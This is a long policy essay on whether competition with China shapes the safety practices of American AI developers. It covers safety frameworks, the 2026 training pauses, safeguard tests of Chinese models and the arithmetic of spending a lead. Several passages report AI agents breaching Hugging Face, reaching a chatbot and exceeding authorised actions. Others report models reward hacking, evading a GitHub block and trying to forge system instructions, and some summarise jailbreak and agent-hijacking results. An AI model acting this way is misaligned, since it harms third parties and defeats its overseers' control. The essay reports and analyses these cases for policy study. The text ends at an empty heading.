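OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

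Unlike Anthropic's main promise, which depends on how close a rival is, OpenAI's clause depends on how careless the rival is. A developer half a year behind could still trigger it. Chinese developers of open-weight models are obvious candidates, because anyone who downloads their models can remove the safeguards.

Z.ai may already have met the condition with GLM-5.2, which UK AISI found did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on separate hacking tasks. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in cybersecurity when it released the model in February 2026, according to its system card. So OpenAI could have argued that summer that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Instead, it announced in August that it was rewriting the framework to make its safeguards stricter.

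Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It described some of the measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless all the relevant developers adopted them. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted them too. Unlike OpenAI, it did not list conditions it would have to meet before doing less.

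### The closest rival is American

Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead applies only if *no* competitor will soon have a comparable model, and its nearest competitors are American. On Epoch AI's mid-2026 index, Anthropic's best model and OpenAI's are 0.3 points apart, or about eight days of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The best Chinese model is eight points behind OpenAI's, or nearly seven months at the same pace.

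Records on Epoch AI's index also fell often between June 2025 and April 2026, standing for a median of seven weeks. OpenAI set seven of the eight records in that period, and Google DeepMind held the other for 23 days. OpenAI was usually breaking its own record, but any long pause would have given an American competitor a good chance to overtake it.

Amodei also puts American rivals closer than Chinese ones, though his figures are larger. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind.

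A six-week delay therefore matters more in the race between American rivals than in the race with China. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about 1.6 points in six weeks, five times the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026. Six weeks is only about a fifth of a Chinese lag of six and a half months.

American companies are also each other's main commercial rivals, since the leading Chinese developers earn far less. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. In his September essay, Amodei blamed "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom that makes the risks of AI more acute.

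Google is a possible example. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) described how the company had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a safety report. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that Google was launching models faster to keep up with the industry. She also said that Google had tested the model's safety, so competition may have delayed the publication of results without reducing the testing.

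The lead over China could still affect Anthropic's policy indirectly. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had highly capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were careful. Anthropic's policy would then require it to match their precautions, unless a careless developer was about to build such a model too. A careless Chinese developer six weeks behind would probably trigger this exception, but one a year behind probably would not. A longer lead over China would therefore make it easier for American companies to hold one another to a high standard.

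### How American companies reacted to Chinese models

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on X that the company would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. R1 may have brought the release forward by a few days, but OpenAI had planned it before R1 came out. On 17 January Altman had announced that outside researchers had tested o3-mini for safety and that he planned to release it in about two weeks.

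OpenAI added the clause about rivals' safeguards less than three months after R1, but the clause doesn't refer to China. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new framework also followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Those reports cover two years in which OpenAI had plenty of American competition, and they don't link the shorter reviews to R1.

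The weeks after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 are a better test. If fear of losing the lead made American developers less careful, some sign of it should have appeared then. Instead, OpenAI paused work on its next model, Astra, on 7 August and announced further delays on 18 August.

This test is imperfect because OpenAI also had a serious security incident that July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI may have felt pressure from China but been swayed more by that incident. It may also have known that Astra was well ahead of Kimi K3 and seen no threat. At most, the episode is evidence that a strong Chinese model doesn't automatically lead American companies to drop precautions.

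Rivals' progress can even be a reason for more safety work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that at a press briefing in August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described an urgency to "prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". If other developers will soon have models that can hack as well as Astra, the world needs better defences, however careful OpenAI is with its own models.

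### The pauses of 2026

The table lists what OpenAI and Anthropic held back from July 2026 onwards, with the reasons they gave.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the July breach | OpenAI | some work with frontier models that could run code or use the internet | the Hugging Face breach |
| from 7 August | OpenAI | internal work on Astra | possibly critical hacking ability |
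| August | OpenAI | two weeks of training for release, and its largest planned training run | the breach and Astra's abilities |
| summer | Anthropic | outside hacking tests and higher-risk training, the latter for several weeks | better alignment and security |
| September | OpenAI | training and testing of its most capable models | safety and security work |
| September | OpenAI | public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | results of internal safety tests |
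| November to January | Anthropic | the start of training for its next frontier model, by at least six weeks | higher safety and security standards |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August measures to the breach and to early evidence that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that paused Astra work could resume only after OpenAI had moved it to a more secure set-up. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said that training runs would have to wait for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, and she set no condition about what competitors did.

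But the August delays were short. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted it ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

The September measures went further. OpenAI's agents had caused more security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a report that the company had dropped plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI discussed both decisions in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

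Anthropic's delay of its next model is the only one in the table that its developer presents as purely preventive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training from November to January, and wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

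Anthropic had also delayed a release earlier in the year. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held back Mythos from February to June. He estimated that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

Amodei wrote in November that AI could not yet build its own successor, so the competitor appendix does not seem to have required any of Anthropic's delays. The new policy may have weakened Anthropic's obligations, but the company was still more cautious than the policy required.

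### Did competitors influence the pauses?

The pauses are strong evidence that American developers don't always need their rivals to stop first. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, though agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI paused training alone later that month, just after Anthropic, its closest rival, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

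Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued for common standards partly because this pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI also complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI was therefore willing to accept some disadvantage on its own, but it wanted rivals to share the burden in future.

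Competition may have had more effect on how long the companies were willing to wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the US Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. If the two delays serve the same purpose, he thinks the right delay is four to six times as long as the one his company will accept alone. The difference may partly have other causes, since Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment, and a company may try a short delay before it supports a longer one.

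American competitors are the more likely reason for that difference. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up less than half of the lead over China but give an American rival enough time to take first place. A law that bound only American companies would remove much of the domestic pressure but would not affect Chinese developers.

A comfortable lead may also have made some delays easier. Anthropic disclosed in its 26 October prospectus that it had postponed its next model. Two weeks later it released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's index, so it probably knew when it decided to wait that it had an unusually strong model ready. Mythos's long delay fits the same pattern, because by Amodei's account Anthropic was several months ahead at the time. OpenAI's September pause fits less well, unless OpenAI believed its unreleased models were ahead of Anthropic's.

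The lead over China hardly changed while the companies' caution changed a lot. Most estimates put the lag at about five to eight months during 2026. Anthropic loosened its written commitments in February, OpenAI tightened its requirements in August, and both delayed training later in the year. A roughly constant lag can't explain changes in opposite directions. The pauses may still have depended on the lead, and American companies might have kept going if a Chinese developer had been only a few weeks behind. No Chinese developer has been that close, so the events of 2026 can't settle the question.

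Other motives are hard to rule out. Siddiqui reports that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. Pausing training frees chips for paying customers, so a pause would have cost OpenAI less than usual, although there is no direct evidence that this influenced its decision. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's essay, and had an interest in appearing responsible. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, but a stock index added them that day, which also led investors to buy.

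Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training, or can check when it starts. The prospectus makes the delay more believable, since a false statement there could have legal consequences. But the prospectus doesn't show that the delay will set Anthropic back six weeks. Anthropic continued its other research and released Claude Fable 5.2 during the delay.

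Competition can also push developers towards safety, and Anthropic's strategy relies on this. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them, and that those companies often then took more interest in the same practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this works but objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race by building frontier models. He adds that a company doesn't need to lead to set an example.

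If OpenAI or Google DeepMind overtakes Anthropic before January and Anthropic still waits to start training until its new safeguards are ready, that would be clearer evidence that its caution doesn't depend on being ahead. But outsiders may never find out if Anthropic starts training early.

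## How much safety work do Chinese developers do while catching up?

As far as outsiders can tell, the leading Chinese developers do less safety work than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since August 2026, several have done more than they used to, as their models became good at hacking and their government grew concerned about misuse. Being behind may explain part of the difference, but releasing models openly and the priorities of Chinese regulators probably explain more.

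### What safeguards do their models have?

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and a company that runs a model for customers can add filters that check each request and answer. People try to get past both with jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer anyway.

DeepSeek's results were the worst. CAISI tested three of its models in September 2025. Even the most secure, the updated R1, complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak. American models complied with 8 per cent. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that a model reads while working for a user. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in simulated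 tests.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. CAISI sent it 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Public hijacking attacks never worked on it. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

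GLM-5.2 refused users who stated a bad purpose, but it never refused when the task was simply to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. Security professionals also write exploits to show that a flaw is serious, so a developer might reasonably allow this. The biology results are harder to defend, because GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

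Filters may account for part of the difference. For these tests, CAISI ran the American models with their companies' filters on and GLM-5.2's downloaded weights without any. This setup matches what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets, but it doesn't show how well Z.ai protects its own service. The DeepSeek results have the same limitation, since CAISI ran those models locally too, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

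The limitation probably doesn't apply to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test four days before the planned release of the weights, so they must have used a hosted version. That version's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network. TechInformed confirmed that Moonshot AI later released the weights.

GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, also had weak safeguards, according to a test by Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, so the comparison with Claude deserves less weight than CAISI's tests. Z.ai published no safeguard results of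 its own for GLM-5.2.

### Promises and grades

In December 2024 a group of Chinese companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. China Media Project (2025) quotes the researcher Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has also published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models.

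The companies that make the strongest Chinese models have published less about safety. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), none of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published its own safety framework. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The table shows eight of the grades alongside the companies' scores on Epoch AI's index in mid-2026. The ninth, France's Mistral AI, got the lowest grade.

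| Company | Best ECI score | Safety score (out of 4.3) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 154.6 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 148.9 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 0.47 | F |

The two rankings are almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean an identical order). Companies further behind the frontier got worse safety grades whether they were Chinese, American or French, as one would expect if being behind made developers careless. But eight companies are a small sample, and the leaders differ from the rest in other ways, such as having far more revenue than the Chinese start-ups.

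The grades also partly measure openness. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. The five that answered took the top five places. A company that tests its models carefully but doesn't disclose that testing would get a poor grade.

Judging by their grades in each subject, Z.ai and Alibaba seem to put more effort into everyday problems than into catastrophic ones. Both got a C− for current harms, which covers matters such as privacy and performance on standard safety benchmarks. That was only slightly worse than OpenAI's C, and better than Meta's D−. But Z.ai and Alibaba both got an F for risk assessment, which includes testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders check.

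Chinese developers do disclose some troubling behaviour by their models. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* found that most of their technical papers from 2026 describe reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by cheating. DeepSeek gave the most detail, reporting that one of its models got around the company's block on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. MiniMax wrote openly about cheating in mathematical proofs but not about attempts to leave a test environment.

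None of the papers reports an incident like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and no outside evaluator has found one. This is only weak reassurance, because Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai publicly listed flaws that GLM-5.3 had found in other people's software, then took the page down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. American companies have no general federal duty to disclose incidents either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of theirs.

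### What the state asks for

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* notes that Chinese companies work under strict content controls and need licences for their services. These controls affect what their models say. In its 2025 tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The same models complied with nearly every malicious request when jailbroken. DeepSeek could evidently shape what its models said, so its weak defences against misuse probably reflected priorities more than a lack of skill.

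The Chinese government has relied more on guidance than on law to address catastrophic risks from AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that the internet regulator, after issuing rules on generative AI, did not rush to add binding ones. The regulator works through a standards committee, TC260, which updates a safety framework every year. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, one state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in hacking.

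Official interest grew during 2026. The newsletter reported in September that the regulator had highlighted loss of control and the combination of AI and biology. Late that month Zeng Yi, who directs a safety institute in Beijing, told Communist Party officials in a party newspaper that nobody should deploy superintelligent AI until scientists had confirmed that people could control it. He compared the possible disaster to Chernobyl. Colville points out that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has named superintelligence as the company's goal.

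The government has also considered restricting the best models. Officials have met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The options included barring public releases, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. In a speech on 17 July, nine days after news of the meetings came out, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for both more openness in AI and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this as a sign that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

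In October China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict exports of the core technology of very large or highly ranked models, including some with at least 2 trillion parameters, and ban exports of AI that generates malware. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, and other open-source exports could get automatic licences. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the public could comment until 15 November.

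The ministry gave safety as its reason and mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure. In their meetings with companies, the officials also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, so the government may care at least as much about keeping Chinese know-how at home. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* made the same point that summer, before the draft appeared.

### Does being behind make developers careless?

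Some Chinese developers became more careful in the autumn of 2026, when American models pulled further ahead in test scores. This is evidence against the idea that falling behind makes Chinese developers less careful.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for about two weeks, which it said it spent testing the model's safety and strengthening its defences, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese company had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release. In October, Moonshot AI announced that it had removed material about hacking from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November.

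The developers gave up little by taking these precautions. The two-week delay was short compared with the months Anthropic held back Mythos, and Moonshot AI says that Kimi K3.1 Pro kept its general coding skills. These precautions therefore don't show that a Chinese developer would give up months of progress for safety.

*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* connects the changes to the October draft, but the dates don't fit well for Moonshot AI. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro about a week after the draft appeared, so it must have filtered the training data before the draft came out. News of the officials' meetings or the alarm over Mythos could have prompted the filtering.

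Moonshot AI explained that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On this view, a follower's model does little harm because stronger ones already exist. A developer that believes this will take more precautions as it catches up, which fits what Z.ai and Moonshot AI did better than the idea that a laggard takes its greatest risks when it is close enough to win.

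A serious weakness in the argument is that Anthropic gives only selected organisations access to its most capable hacking models, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Kimi scored only 3 percentage points below Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark. Artificial Analysis rated it the best open-weight model at hacking and found that it refused no questions on safety grounds. It was a real advance for attackers without access to Mythos 5. Moonshot AI's rule would also let the company release more dangerous models each year, as long as an American company had a better one.

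A shortage of money and chips may also explain why Chinese developers do less safety work. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it launched Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Safety tests need the same chips that serve customers. But resources alone can't explain the safety grades. Alibaba, a technology giant, got almost exactly the same score as Z.ai, and xAI, which has plenty of money by Chinese start-ups' standards, scored lower than both.

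Open release reduces the incentive to build safeguards, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them, but developers can still build strong ones. In CAISI's 2025 study, the jailbreak rarely worked on the four American models, which included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Regulation is the explanation that best fits the pattern of safety work. Chinese companies do relatively well on the everyday harms that the state watches closely and badly on dangerous capabilities, which until recently it mostly left unregulated. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving safety strategy to the government, which they called "complete passivity". If this explanation is right, Chinese developers would do more safety work when Beijing demanded it, whether they were three months behind or nine.

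### Can followers copy safety as well as capability?

A follower can save time on safety, as on capability, by using methods others have already developed. Z.ai initially limited GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking features to approved security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview in April. In September Z.ai and Concordia AI published a report that discussed removing dangerous material from training data. GLM-5.2's resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking suggests that a company half a year behind can build much stronger defences than DeepSeek had in 2025.

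If followers can copy safety work cheaply, being behind could even make them safer. They would get tested methods without paying for the research, and could learn from the leaders' experience which abilities to worry about. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach became public.

A borrowed safety method may not be enough for a new model, as Moonshot AI's filtering shows. On the company's own hacking benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent, while a similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so filtering removed less than 10 points from a rise that would otherwise have been more than 57. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it while general coding skill keeps improving. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

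Similarly, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai set out to build a better programming agent and got a model that was also very good at finding security flaws. A developer has to test its own model to discover unexpected abilities like this, and Z.ai and Alibaba got failing grades for testing.

Progress has also been uneven across types of risk. In the headline of its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI said that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In its next update, in August, it announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed an important threshold. Developers can easily copy and test refusals, but no company has shown that it can reliably control a much more capable system.

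### Why open release leaves less time to prepare

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, its developer can decide who uses it, watch for misuse, ban accounts and improve the filters later. Others can use that time to repair their defences. The time runs out when an open-weight model reaches the same level:

time to prepare = months until an open-weight developer matches the ability + months it then keeps the weights private

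After Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April, its first users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). If that comparison is fair, defenders had a little under five months before the weights of a similarly capable model were public, and only about two weeks of that came from Z.ai's decision to delay the release.

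If Z.ai had kept the weights private and put good filters on its service, the time would have lasted until another developer released an equally capable open model. But Z.ai released the weights, so anyone with the hardware could run GLM-5.3 without filters and alter it. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its normal abilities. CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse that model. Better refusals in an open-weight model may stop casual misuse, but they do much less to stop a skilled attacker.

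A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should release weights in stages, and only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires some large companies that host the model for others to pass a safety review, but criminals can ignore the licence.

Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers already using a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Without it, the hackers might still have succeeded by using another open model or writing their own tools.

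Open models also help defenders. Moonshot AI argues that they let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Z.ai reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3. But defenders still have to fix each flaw and persuade users to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody missed. Defenders therefore gain most if they get a model first, and releasing it to everyone at once removes that advantage.

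Keeping weights private would preserve it for longer, and Alibaba did this with its latest flagship Qwen model. Ding and Anderson present the decision as part of the new caution about hacking. But Alibaba had already kept the weights of Qwen3.7-Max private in May, before news of the officials' meetings or the draft controls, so it may simply have wanted customers to pay for its best model.

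## How much time for safety could the lead buy?

If only American developers chose to slow down, their present lead would last somewhere between six and 14 months. It would last six months if Chinese developers continued at full speed, and 14 if they slowed considerably because they had fewer new American models and methods to learn from.

### Amodei's argument

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By pacing, he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, while training continues. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world,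 and studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and act coherently, so researchers can now study those dangers.

He also thinks there is little time left. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

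Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, but he expects Chinese projects to overtake them if they slow down by more than their lead. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he asks Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation.

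Amodei had made part of this argument in January, when he wrote that restricting chip sales to China would give democratic countries a "buffer" to build AI more carefully, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026).

### The arithmetic of spending a lead

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *f* of its full speed, while the follower keeps advancing at the leader's old pace. The lead then shrinks by 1 − *f* months every month, so

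time until the follower draws level = *L* ÷ (1 − *f*)

A leader that is seven months ahead and slows to half speed stays ahead for 14 months. It makes seven months' worth of progress in that time, so the slowdown delays it by seven months. If it stops completely, the follower catches up in seven months, and the delay is again seven months. No matter how much the leader slows down, it can delay more capable AI only until the follower would have built it.

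The sum changes if the follower depends on the leader. Let *k* be the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader's. When the leader slows to *f*, the follower's speed falls to 1 − *k* + *kf*, and the lead shrinks by only (1 − *k*)(1 − *f*) months every month. The total delay becomes

*L* ÷ (1 − *k*)

The table shows both cases for a lead of seven months.

| Leader's speed | Time until level, *k* = 0 | Delay gained | Time until level, *k* = 0.5 | Delay gained |
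|---|---|---|---|---|
| stopped | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| half | 14 months | 7 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| nine tenths | 70 months | 7 months | 140 months | 14 months |

A delay of 14 months would be near the bottom of the range Amodei wants. To gain a year from a seven-month lead, *k* must be at least 0.42, and to gain two years, at least 0.71. If unreleased models add two months to the lead, these minimums drop to 0.25 and 0.63.

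Nobody has measured *k*. IFP estimates that distillation wins back half of the American lead, but this doesn't mean *k* is 0.5, because *k* is a share of China's speed, not of the gap. The estimate does imply that Chinese developers would be about 13 months behind if they had no American models to learn from. If American companies stopped work and Chinese developers immediately lost all the benefits of following, they would therefore need about 13 months to catch up. In practice they would lose those benefits gradually, because they could still learn from models already on the market. A complete stop would therefore give more than the present six and a half months but less than 13. ChinaTalk, which also counts copied methods and cheaper training data, puts the upper figure at 13 to 14 months.

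Few leaders would want to use up the whole lead, because the race would then resume with the two sides level. If the leader kept three months of a seven-month lead, using the other four would give it eight months for safety at *k* = 0.5, or four months if the follower is independent.

### What if the leader is also faster?

Amodei's limit assumes that both sides can move equally fast. Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought disputes this. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), he argues that America's lead of a few months matters less than its advantage in computing power, which he puts at nine to one. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so he estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast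 at equal capability.

If Parrack is right, the follower's top speed is only 53 per cent of the leader's, so a leader that slowed to 53 per cent of full speed would keep its lead indefinitely. A leader seven months ahead that slowed to a quarter of full speed would stay ahead for about 25 months and delay its own progress by 19. If it stopped completely, the follower would catch up in 13 months, so stopping would produce a shorter delay than slowing to a quarter of full speed.

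The record since 2024 doesn't show such a difference in speed, because the lag in months has stayed roughly constant. But Chinese developers had American models to learn from in those years, and Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research. On Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese models would need about a year to reach the latest American record at their pace since January 2025. A complete stop by American developers might therefore give a year for safety work, even if it didn't slow Chinese developers down.

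The advantage also depends on whether each country's companies pool their chips. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies remain rivals. Four equal Chinese companies that did so would have slightly more computing power than the American company in his comparison.

A leading company that gives up a large share of its chips may lose less of its lead than one might expect because, as ChinaTalk points out, each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. On IFP's figures, each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months, so halving the computing power of American companies would shorten their lead by that much, as long as American and Chinese supplies kept growing at the same rate.

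ChinaTalk also considers a rule that requires companies to test finished models for longer before releasing them. This wouldn't slow research, but it would deprive Chinese developers of new material to learn from. If following the Americans saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay every release by another six, the true gap might stay the same or even widen.

### Faster research, theft and wrong estimates

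AI that speeds up research widens a lead in capability but doesn't necessarily make it last longer. Suppose that AI assistance triples the pace of any developer whose models reach a certain level, and that China reaches this level seven months after the United States. By then, American models have advanced by what would ordinarily take 21 months. If American companies stop at that point, Chinese developers at the tripled pace still catch up in seven months. They would need 21 months only if they lacked the chips to use AI in the same way.

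A leader whose pace had tripled would also need a deeper cut to slow down, since a cut of two thirds would only return it to its old speed. Amodei wants speed limits on the use of AI to build its own successors, so under his plan the leader would give up what might be the quickest way to widen its lead.

Theft could end the lead in a day. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or the research secrets behind them, and he doubts that American companies are on course to protect themselves against a state. A slowdown gives companies time to improve their security, which is one of Parrack's reasons for supporting it, but it also keeps a stolen model at the frontier for longer. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it.

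A leader that overestimates its lead could fall behind without noticing. Suppose American companies believe they are seven months ahead and plan to work at half speed for 14 months, but their true lead is four months and Chinese developers don't depend on them. Chinese developers would catch up after eight months and be three months ahead by the end of the plan. A mistake about dependence can be worse. If American companies are right about the seven-month lead but assume that *k* is 0.5, they might plan 28 months at half speed. If *k* is really zero, they would finish seven months behind.

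The leading developers could abandon a slowdown once they saw the gap closing, and a moderate slowdown would give them more warning than a complete stop. But each Chinese company tends to release new flagship models about six months apart. If the leaders were working at half speed, they could lose three months of their lead between one release and the next. Measurements of unreleased models would give earlier warning.

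### How large a lead do people want?

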